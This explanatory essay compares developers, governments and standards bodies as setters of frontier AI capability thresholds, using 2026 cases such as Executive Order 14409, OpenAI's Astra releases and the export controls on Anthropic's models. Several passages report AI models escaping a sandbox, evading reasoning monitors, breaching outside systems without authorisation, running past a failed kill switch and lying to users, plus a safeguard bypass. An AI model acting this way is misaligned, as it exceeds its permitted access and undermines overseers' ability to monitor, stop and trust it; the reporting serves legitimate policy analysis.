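# Who should decide which frontier AI capabilities are released: developers, governments and standards bodies compared

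## What a capability threshold is and which decisions it involves

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability any developer has reached so far. These models write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long computer tasks without help. Several of their abilities are as useful to attackers as to defenders. For example, a model that finds flaws in a program can help the program's owner repair them or a criminal exploit them. In 2026 developers began to release their most capable models in access tiers, with some capabilities open to the public and the rest restricted to approved organisations. According to the research group Epoch AI, the April 2026 version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview went to participants in Project Glasswing, the company's programme for approved partners.

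A capability threshold is a stated level of ability, such as carrying out a network attack unaided, at which a model must meet extra safeguards or limits. Developers wrote the early thresholds themselves in frontier safety frameworks, which are published documents that state a company's thresholds and what it will do when a model reaches them. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reported that three companies had such frameworks and that no regulator yet used capability thresholds. That changed on 2 June 2026, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Under the order, the US government designates some models as "covered frontier models" based on a classified test of their cyber capability.

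### From a test result to a limit on access

Someone has to make several decisions before a test score leads to a locked feature. Network attacks are a convenient example for tracing these decisions.

Someone first has to define the dangerous capability, for example taking over a company's network without human help. A tester then builds a task to approximate that capability, runs the model on it, and gets a number, perhaps the share of attempts that succeeded. Someone has to judge whether that number means the model has the capability as defined. If so, someone chooses the safeguards, which might be filters on certain requests, account monitoring, tighter security around the model's parameters, or a delayed release. Finally, someone decides who may still use the capability, since some users, such as a bank's security team, have good reason to want it.

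No single body has to make all of these choices, or is well placed to do so. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies know what their models can do and how customers use them, while governments have intelligence on hostile groups and society's weak points. Executive Order 14409 already divides the work.

| Decision | Who holds it under Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|
| Define the dangerous capability | The President, who confined the test to "advanced cyber capabilities" |
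| Build the test | The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, in consultation with White House and Commerce officials |
| Judge whether a model has reached the level | The director of the NSA, in consultation with other officials |
| Choose the safeguards for release | The developer, since the order prescribes none |
| Choose the early users | The developer and the government together, if the developer joins a voluntary framework |

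The drafting is unclear about what the NSA director decides. The agencies are to "determine the threshold", and the next sentence gives "such a determination" to the director. That could mean deciding whether a particular model meets the threshold or setting the threshold itself, and the difference matters to a developer who wants to know whom to persuade.

A developer can decline to hand over its model early, and the order expressly rules out a mandatory licence, but the developer cannot refuse the label. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that developers cannot opt out of the NSA's assessment and that the agency might not tell them the result.

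The first row of the table matters because a definition can leave out a dangerous capability. A model that gave expert help with a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not be a covered frontier model, however dangerous, because the definition does not include biology. Developers' own frameworks range more widely, over chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyber attack, persuasion and autonomy, but they are also selective, and a risk that no framework names will have no test and therefore no threshold. Future of Being Human's *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence* treats the differences between company frameworks as evidence of how firms choose which risks to prioritize.

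The choice of who gets access to a model can matter more commercially than the assessment of the model. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework*, the policy consultant Michelle De Mooy (2026) counted roughly 100 organisations with approved access in August 2026 and found no published criteria for approval. She calls this industrial policy without accountability. Even someone who thinks the NSA is the right judge of hacking ability could agree with her, since being good at assessing cyber attacks doesn't qualify an agency to decide which hospitals and software firms get early access.

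British MPs on the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee want a different division of responsibility. Their report, *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026), lists ten gaps in the UK's arrangements, starting with the lack of definitions of acceptable harm. According to the Society for Computers & Law's summary, *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, ministers would decide which risks society should accept, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) would supply technical evidence, and a new regulator would enforce the limits. The committee had heard that companies currently apply different thresholds and judge for themselves whether their systems meet them.

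### Compute, capability and risk

Policy documents use the word "threshold" for three different measurements.

A compute threshold is an amount of computation used to train a model. Officials can measure it easily and developers can forecast it before training starts, so the EU's AI Act uses one. But it is a poor measure of danger. De Mooy notes that after the main training run, developers can change what a model does with further training that takes too little compute to cross the threshold. Koessler and colleagues would use compute only as a first filter, to pick out models to examine more closely.

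A capability threshold is defined by what a model can do. Capability is a closer indicator of danger but still an imperfect one, because harm also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, how competent they are and how well their targets have prepared. Koessler and colleagues make capability the main trigger for extra safeguards.

A risk threshold states how much harm, at what likelihood, is too much. In its simplest form it compares an estimate with a limit:

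R = p × s, and the release may go ahead only if R ≤ T

Here p is the probability of the harm over some period, s is its size, R is the resulting risk and T is the level of risk the decision-maker will tolerate. For a danger that existed before the model did, such as cybercrime, p should be the increase in probability the model causes.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the yearly chance of an attack on a power grid that causes $10 billion in losses is 2% without a certain model and 2.5% with it. The half-point increase adds an expected loss of $50 million a year (0.005 × $10 billion). If the developer restricts the model to approved security firms and the increase falls to 0.1 percentage points, the expected extra loss falls to $10 million a year. With T at $20 million, the restricted release passes and the open one fails, even though the model's capability is the same in both cases.

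Multiplying likelihood by severity is only one way to combine them, and Koessler and colleagues define risk more broadly, as a "combination" of the two. Multiplication gives the same result for a certain single death and a one-in-a-thousand chance of a thousand deaths. Many regulators treat these risks differently, setting separate limits for accidents that kill one person and accidents that kill many.

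Risk thresholds come closest to what people care about, but they depend on a probability, p, that is very hard to estimate. There are few past incidents to count, so the estimates come from modelling and from asking experts. TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk. Is governance keeping up?* describes an MIT-led survey in which 272 experts judged 18 of 24 categories of AI risk to have more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes over five years. Catastrophe meant upwards of a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or something comparable. Such answers can rank risks roughly, but they are a poor basis for telling a 2% chance from a 2.5% one.

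Koessler and colleagues therefore propose to use risk thresholds indirectly. The decision-maker sets a tolerated level of risk, maps how a model's abilities could lead to harm, and sets the capability threshold at the level of ability where the estimated risk would exceed the tolerated level. Day-to-day decisions then rest on capability tests, which are much more reliable than risk estimates. They want the risk estimate to inform the capability threshold, but not dictate it.

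### Why no test supplies the tolerated level

Evidence can in principle determine p and s but not T, because T depends on how much harm someone is willing to accept in return for something else.

Older industries have had to set numerical limits on risk. US aviation rules limit the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between two such limits, many industries require operators to keep reducing risk until the cost of doing so is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

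The survey that Koessler and colleagues cite found that acceptable yearly likelihoods for accidents that kill a thousand people ranged from 1 in a million, a British limit for transporting dangerous substances, to 1 in 100 billion, a Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels. Some of this 100,000-fold gap exists because the activities differ. But it also reflects the regulators' different value judgments, rather than different measurements, on questions such as what the activity is worth, how much a firm should have to spend to save a life, and whether it is worse to forbid something harmless or to permit something deadly.

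Frontier AI raises the same questions, with less information to answer them. There is no agreed way to weigh faster drug discovery against a higher chance of a disabled hospital network, and the people who benefit may not be the people who are harmed. A cyber specialist can say with authority that a model completes a certain attack, but her opinion on whether the public should accept the consequences counts for no more than anyone else's. Koessler and colleagues conclude that regulators are the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds, and the Commons committee wants a government accountable to Parliament to make the choice. Meanwhile, companies make it by default, since every release implies some level of risk that the company was willing to accept.

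### One test and three rules

Deciding whether a model has reached a threshold seems technical, but it also involves value judgements. AISI has built a simulated attack on a corporate network called "The Last Ones". It has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. No earlier model had finished it. In AISI's later *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer version of the same model finished it in 6 of 10 attempts.

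A threshold such as "can take over a small corporate network unaided" doesn't specify how often the model has to succeed.

| Rule for "can" | Earlier version (3 of 10) | Later version (6 of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Finishes at least once | Reached | Reached |
| Finishes in at least half of attempts | Not reached | Reached |
| Finishes in at least 80% of attempts | Not reached | Not reached |

The choice of rule determines whether restrictions apply to both versions, one or neither, even before accounting for the statistical uncertainty in a sample of ten. None of these rules is unusual. AISI uses success rates of 50% and 80% when it estimates how long a task a model can handle.

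One argument for the "at least once" standard is that attackers can try again. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success and the attempts are independent, five attempts give an 83% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.7⁵). So the earlier version, which fails the 80% rule on single attempts, would pass it on batches of five. But the simulated network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alerts. On a real network, defenders might well detect a clumsy first attempt and block any more. AISI says it cannot tell from these results whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

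The result also depends on how much computation the tester allows. AISI stopped each attempt at 100 million tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes, and performance was still improving at that limit. If a threshold doesn't specify a limit, the tester can change the result by choosing a higher or lower one.

The strict reading will hold back some models that would have done little damage, but the 80% rule will let through some models that succeed more often than they fail. Which mistake is worse depends on how much risk is tolerated. It would be odd to leave that judgment to whoever writes the test protocol, but this is what happens when a threshold does not specify a rule.

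### The bodies that could decide

A regulator is a public authority with legal power to make firms follow rules and penalise those that do not. Australia announced plans for one on 10 November 2026. According to the law firm Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), it would enforce duties on frontier developers through significant penalties and draw on technical expertise from the country's AI Safety Institute, but the government has not yet said which models the duties will cover.

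A standards body is an organisation that writes agreed technical rules, which become binding only when a legislature writes them into law, a buyer puts them into a contract, or a market in practice shuts out firms that ignore them. The Australian plan gives statutory force to the country's AI Standards. AISI is at an earlier stage. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), it says it does not want to mandate requirements and hopes to develop good practice that might later inform formal standards. An executive order is a weak substitute for a statute because, as De Mooy explains, a president can use one to enforce powers that Congress has already granted but not to create new binding rules.

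A self-regulatory organisation is a private body that writes and enforces rules for the firms that fund it, usually under a government agency. The American model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokers. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on an AI equivalent, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies hope to launch it by early 2027 and are going ahead without government oversight, so the comparison with FINRA is imperfect so far.

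An industry-government consortium is a standing group of firms and public agencies that develops standards or tests. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology runs one with about 280 members, but FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* found no public record of the consortium's meetings or accomplishments.

Government testing offices are a different kind of body. The Commons committee says that AISI "is not a regulator". Its American counterpart is CAISI, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which by October 2026 had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It evaluates models and takes part in the administration's pre-release testing, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

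By the end of 2026, there were four views on who should decide. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wants each company to take responsibility for its own products. Executive Order 14409 places the judgement in the executive branch. The Commons committee and the Australian government want a regulator created by statute, and Chris Lehane of OpenAI has also called on the US government to set up a regulatory body. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposes a US-backed standards body, possibly modelled on FINRA, to which developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Business Standard's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for global standards body for frontier AI* adds that he thinks submission could later become mandatory.

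## The case for letting developers set their own thresholds

Developers set capability thresholds before any government did, and they have good arguments for continuing to do so. A developer can test a model earlier and more thoroughly than an outside body can, because it has access during training and can remove the safeguards to see what the model does without them.

Developers can also act quickly. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, a notice dated 7 August 2026, describes tests from the previous few days on Astra, then an unreleased model. The night before the notice, OpenAI had concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had the highest level of hacking ability in its framework. When the notice came out, the company was already pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet tighter security rules. An agency would first have needed the test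 results, and could hardly have moved faster.

Thresholds written in advance often turn out to be badly worded, and a company can fix its own. Anthropic (2026) issued four versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between 24 February and 26 May. Readers of the February version noticed that a threshold about doubling the rate of AI progress could refer either to researchers' productivity or to the pace at which AI capabilities improve. Within six weeks Anthropic had clarified that it meant the latter, whereas a legislature would have had to pass an amendment.

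Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued in September 2026 that labs already have strong natural incentives to move at a safe pace, according to the law firm Fladgate's monthly *AI Round-Up* (2026). The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind were calling for a slower pace at the time. Presumably the reasoning is that a developer whose model helps someone disable a hospital will lose customers, face lawsuits and invite regulation, so it has selfish reasons to test carefully. If those reasons are strong enough, an outside threshold adds delay and changes few decisions.

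Developers' incentives to prevent harm are strongest when the harm is quick and easy to trace, as when an AI agent deletes a customer's files. They are weaker when victims cannot tell which model an attacker used, or when the losses are larger than the company could pay. In those cases the developer collects the revenue from a release while other people carry much of the risk, so even a conscientious company has a reason to tolerate more risk than the public would.

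Supporters can also point out that voluntary frameworks have spread. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* counts 11 companies that followed Anthropic's 2023 example, and traces laws in California, New York and the EU partly to these documents. Even under such laws, developers write many of the thresholds. OpenAI, for example, set its own risk tiers in the *Frontier Governance Framework* it produced to comply with Californian and EU rules.

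### Who decides inside the company

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research). The company includes a capability only if it could lead to severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

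Each category has a High threshold, for models that significantly increase the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and a Critical threshold, for models that open a new kind of route to such harm. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automatically find and exploit useful flaws. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or devise and carry out novel attacks on such systems from a general instruction.

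OpenAI may release a model rated High only once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model rated Critical also needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified them.

The decision begins with automated tests, for which staff have chosen indicative scores in advance. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, which can ask for deeper testing, such as attacks by human experts. The group weighs all the evidence, so a high score alone does not determine its conclusion. It then assesses the proposed safeguards and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a delegate decides. The chief executive's office also appoints the group's members and can act without the group. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

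Anthropic's policy has thresholds for help with known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1), help with novel ones (CB-2), and automated AI research. The company publishes a Risk Report on its models and safeguards every three to six months. Its outside check is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects board members and whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the trust the power to request an external review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers.

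METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compared twelve developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The comparison included Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which had reached version 3.0. Google calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels.

| Developer | Who decides | Who can overrule or check |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The chief executive or a delegate, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | The board can reverse the decision, and its Safety and Security Committee can review it |
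| Anthropic | Management, including a Responsible Scaling Officer | The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request external review of Risk Reports |
| Google DeepMind | Internal governance bodies at Google | Google's own leadership |

All of these people work for the company or sit on a body it created. They may be careful, but an outsider who thinks a threshold is too high has nobody to appeal to.

### GPT-6 Astra, from first suspicion to sale

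OpenAI kept testing Astra after the August notice and published its conclusions on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). The model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws during training, OpenAI built a second version of the test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did far better on this version than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and in the process found and used two previously unknown flaws.

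In tests led by human experts, Astra found a way into a hardened browser on its own, escaped the sandbox meant to contain such attacks, and ran commands on the host computer. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system, starting from an ordinary user account. OpenAI judged this enough to make Astra its first Critical model.

OpenAI released the model two days later. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026), a limited set of organisations got access first, and paying ChatGPT users were to follow within days. The version they received had strict limits on hacking requests. OpenAI reserved advanced cybersecurity work for a small group of testers and planned to widen access later through Daybreak Blue, a programme for defenders.

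It is debatable whether those limits were strict enough for a model that can break into well-protected systems. Astra refused 91.5% of OpenAI's test attempts to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That left the company's filters and account monitoring to catch the remaining attempts, about one in twelve. The framework gives no figure for "sufficiently minimize", so the chief executive had to decide what it meant.

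OpenAI disclosed a weakness in its monitoring, which depends partly on reading the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Its *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling that reasoning and could sometimes evade the monitors when testers asked it to. Six days after release, OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to add that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability. A company trying to hide bad news would not have published either statement. However, OpenAI both found the problem and decided that the release could go ahead.

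The rule about halting development did not work as neatly in practice as its wording suggests. In 2025 OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. On 18 August 2026, when Astra was already suspected of being Critical, the company was still promising a revision in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused some training for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned run, but smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls. OpenAI could argue that it had not yet confirmed the Critical rating, but an outside inspector might have said that the rule was meant for models suspected of being Critical.

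*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had earlier complained that OpenAI had not worked out its response to Critical capabilities and that the framework was not much of a commitment. The first complaint proved correct, since OpenAI was designing Critical safeguards while developing the model that needed them. The second is too harsh as a description of what followed, because the company delayed training and restricted the product.

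### How developers chose approved users

Anthropic gave access to its Mythos cybersecurity model through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI has an equivalent programme called Daybreak. Both aim to let firms responsible for widely used software find and repair its flaws before attackers have a similar tool. Anthropic (2026) later announced that it was extending Glasswing to about 150 new organisations in more than fifteen countries. De Mooy counted roughly 100 approved organisations in August, but the two figures may not cover the same programmes.

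The companies picked the participants themselves until July 2026. The administration then began to approve them, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*.

How developers chose who got access is harder to establish. In October 2024 Anthropic described a plan for tiered access in which it would judge potential partners on their overall trustworthiness and how beneficial their intended use was. OpenAI lists identity checks, existing customer relationships and different usage limits for different users among the measures it might apply. These are sensible things to check, but neither company set out in those documents a minimum standard for applicants or a way to challenge a refusal.

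Letting the developer choose has practical advantages. The developer can watch how an approved user behaves and cut off access the same day, and it knows which safeguards it has relaxed for whom. But it also sells to many of the organisations on the list. A bank that already spends heavily on the developer's products is easy to vet and profitable to keep as a customer, while a small hospital network may need the help more and have no contact at the developer. Even an honest developer could favour the bank without intending to.

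### The pledge Anthropic withdrew

A company that sets its own thresholds can abandon them as well as correct them. According to GovAI, Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that pledge. The company now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and publishes safety goals that it describes as nonbinding. In April it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, as any company is.

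Anthropic explained that its thresholds had turned out to be far more ambiguous than it expected. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. It supported a laboratory trial to find out, but those results were also ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

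Anthropic also said that the federal government was more interested in competitiveness than in safety, and that no company could build some safeguards alone. As an example of such a safeguard, it cited a RAND report that called protecting a model from theft by the most capable state hackers "currently not possible" and said it would likely require help from national security agencies.

Anthropic says it considered keeping the pledge and defining the later safeguards so loosely that it would always comply, but rejected this as contrary to the policy's purpose. That deserves some credit, and an admitted retreat is better than a meaningless pledge. But a promise to pause is easy to keep until a model comes close to the threshold. By Anthropic's account, some of its models had clearly approached the thresholds, and it rewrote the policy before reaching the higher levels, where the pledge would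 have been hardest to keep.

Anthropic's explanation also weakens the wider case for letting developers set their own thresholds. If the required safeguards depend on rivals and security agencies, knowing its own models well is not enough for Anthropic to keep the risk within the limit it set.

### Different limits for the same danger

OpenAI allows itself to lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor. These conditions are reasonable, and the logic is hard to fault, since withholding a capability achieves little if attackers can get it elsewhere. But the provision means that one company's level of caution can depend on the least careful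 company in the market.

Anthropic and OpenAI already set different thresholds for automated AI research. Anthropic's is roughly a doubling of the pace of progress, or two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate in a single year. OpenAI's Critical level requires either a superhuman research agent or a generational improvement in one-fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024, sustained for several months. A model that tripled the pace of progress would therefore cross Anthropic's threshold, but could remain below OpenAI's Critical level if it did not count as a superhuman researcher.

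OpenAI alone has two definitions of serious harm. Its own framework sets the threshold at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its document for California and the EU includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. OpenAI removed persuasion from its own framework in 2025, partly because it did not fit the company's definition of severe harm, but because of legal obligations, the document for California and the EU covers harmful manipulation, though only in exploratory form.

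Some variety in thresholds is useful while nobody knows where the right one lies, because developers can learn from each other's mistakes. But if four developers restrict a capability at a sensible point and a fifth sets its threshold too high, attackers will use the fifth developer's model.

### What the developers missed

An incident in July 2026 also weakened the claim that developers know their models best. During a hacking evaluation, OpenAI's agents compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had the access to see what its agents were doing, but it later explained that its monitoring had concentrated on the uses it considered riskiest and had not covered every training run and test in which models could use tools.

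It then quickly expanded the monitoring, which took an estimated 20% or so of the computing power used by the monitored activity. The quick expansion fits the argument about speed. But problems continued. Fladgate describes an incident on 20 September in which an automated kill switch failed and a model ran for more than two hours before engineers stopped it by hand. The same summary lists containment failures at Google, Anthropic and Meta.

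Developers can also choose who checks their work. In September Anthropic declined to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to the UK's AI Security Institute for testing before release, which it could do because the British arrangement is voluntary.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

The best evidence for trusting developers came on 28 September, when OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to the model it had launched a few weeks earlier. Fladgate reports that the new version was adept at lying to users during internal tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" and that the company had to balance persistence in completing tasks against unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI found the fault with its own tests and gave up a flagship release because of it, much as one would expect from Zuckerberg's argument.

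But the decision is weaker evidence about capability thresholds than it first appears. It concerned lying to users, which is a behavior, while High and Critical describe what a model can do. OpenAI had also been willing to release a Critical model earlier in the month. GPT-6.1 Astra missed an internal standard, so outsiders cannot easily tell where that standard was set or whether a later model met the same one.

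The timing also makes the cancellation harder to interpret. OpenAI had just disclosed that its agents had gained unauthorised access to government websites in Australia and the United States, and the White House met AI company leaders the day after the cancellation. A company under that much scrutiny has unusually strong reasons to be careful, but the case for self-set thresholds depends on developers showing the same restraint when they are under less scrutiny.

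OpenAI has since tightened its procedures. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes a safety review that a model must pass at each stage from research to internal use to public release. The company also now uses safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Its Safety Advisory Group may review the conclusions, and the board committee oversees them.

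In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model for everyday work, GPT-6.2 Sol. Both are rated Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry, according to CoinGape's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Major AI Performance Upgrades*. OpenAI was therefore selling two more Critical models to ordinary subscribers within three months of its first Critical designation. It restricts certain high-risk hacking requests and plans to support approved defensive research through Daybreak.

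InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), a Russian-language news report, says that GPT-6.2 Astra is OpenAI's first public model rated High for AI self-improvement. Under the 2025 framework, that rating specifically requires stronger security around the model but does not limit who may use it.

Competition makes any further delay expensive. In his November round-up, the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz put Google's new Gemini 4 Neon one point behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a widely used index of model performance, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 three points ahead. A developer that holds a model back for two months can expect its customers to have other models to switch to.

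## The case for the executive branch, and its use in 2026

A developer that delays a release on its own loses customers to its rivals, but a government can make those rivals wait too. A government can also stop a release that a developer is determined to make. A committee inside a company cannot make rivals wait, and an industry body could do neither unless a law or contract gave it the power.

The executive branch also has secret information that helps it judge how dangerous a hacking model is. The harm depends partly on facts that developers can't look up, such as which software flaws foreign intelligence services already know about. The NSA breaks into foreign networks and helps protect American ones, so it can compare a model's abilities with real attackers' methods. If a model only reproduces what hostile governments can already do, the main new danger comes from criminals, and developers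 should design their safeguards with criminals in mind. A company that tests its models on public hacking challenges would struggle to tell whether they go beyond what those governments can do.

Under a developer's own framework, an outsider who finds a dangerous fault can report it to the developer and hope for a response. A government gives that outsider somewhere else to report it. Officials may also choose early users that developers have little commercial reason to seek out. For example, Executive Order 14409 directs the Department of Homeland Security to help "rural hospitals, community banks, and local utilities" get access to covered frontier models where appropriate.

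Export controls are a precedent for executive review of AI releases. Governments have long reviewed dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses, before companies may sell it abroad. The US Commerce Department requires export licences for some machine tools, computer chips and encryption products, and few people think the manufacturer should make the final decision on whether a foreign army may buy them.

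These arguments work best for emergencies and for judging foreign threats. They are less convincing on how much risk the public should tolerate. A president can claim the right to make that choice because he or she answers to voters, but voters can't hold a president accountable for a risk threshold that they haven't been shown.

### What Executive Order 14409 provides

Earlier drafts of the order were stricter. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, Trump abandoned a draft in May that would have given the government 90 days of access to each model, and an early unsigned draft reportedly made the review mandatory. The version he signed on 2 June cut the period to 30 days and made participation voluntary.

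The text in the Federal Register gave agencies 60 days to build the classified test of hacking ability and to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer that joins can ask whether a model still in development counts as a covered frontier model. It can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who get the model early. The government must protect the developer's trade secrets in the meantime.

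The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, which may come well before the public launch. A developer planning a two-week partner preview could therefore hand over its model 44 days before the public gets it.

The order gives officials time to test a model but no power over its release. If NSA testers found something alarming on day 29, they could ask the developer to delay the release, but the developer could refuse. The order contains no penalty for refusing or for staying out of the framework.

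The clause on licensing provides only that nothing "in this section" authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new AI models. A later clause preserves the powers that departments already have under other laws. The order therefore created no licensing power but left existing ones intact, including those the Commerce Department already used to license exports.

### The export order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

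Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards against hacking requests and was released for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a few partners in Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government and the UK's AISI helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, and no tester found a universal way to defeat them.

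Researchers at Amazon then found a narrower way around the safeguards, and the government learned of their report. On 12 June Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, signed a letter requiring Anthropic to get a licence before it gave any foreign person access to either model. The requirement covered foreigners in the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic.

Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, and it took effect immediately. The restriction applied to foreigners, but the company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

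The legal basis was new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the department relied on two powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets the department tell a particular company that it needs a licence because its goods might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

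To use those powers against Anthropic, Commerce had to take two further steps. It had to treat an AI model as a controlled technology, which it had apparently never done before, and treat use of a model over the internet as an export, even though the user never receives a copy. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had told companies that remote use of software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought the department did not already have that power.

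Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported capabilities gave a factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence. But it found no precedent for requiring a licence on that basis for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

An export control was also poorly suited to this danger because it sorts users by nationality, whereas the danger from a safeguard bypass depends on what the user wants to do. If Anthropic had been able to separate American users from foreign ones, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while a British hospital's programmers would have lost access.

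Most of the public evidence on whether the bypass was dangerous enough to justify the government's response comes from Anthropic, which had a strong interest in the answer. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and officials had offered only verbal evidence. When it tried the tasks from the Amazon report on other models, several less capable ones found the same software flaws. The report contained one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could produce it, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

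If those results are right, the bypass gave foreign attackers almost nothing they lacked and raised the probability of harm by close to zero. The Commerce Department may have had secret evidence to the contrary. When a decision rests on classified material, it is hard for outsiders to judge whether the government overreacted. In this case, they have a detailed account from the company and very little from the department.

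### How the government lifted the controls

Mythos 5 came back first, although it had fewer safeguards. On 26 June Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees from the licence requirement, and Anthropic restored the model to a set of American organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure. This made some sense, since officials knew who those users were. Fortune (2026) reported that it was unclear what Anthropic had needed to do to satisfy the government.

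Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June. In the statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he referred to his department's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, meaning the risk that they would reach users or be put to uses that the government wanted to block. Fable 5 returned the next day, after 19 days offline.

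Anthropic had added a new filter in the meantime. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before. CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had ordered the restriction.

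The company also made four commitments to the government:

- It will give officials earlier access to major new models and their safeguards, with its own staff on hand during testing.
- It will quickly report serious bypasses and patterns of misuse.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It will work towards a voluntary security and testing standard for the whole industry.

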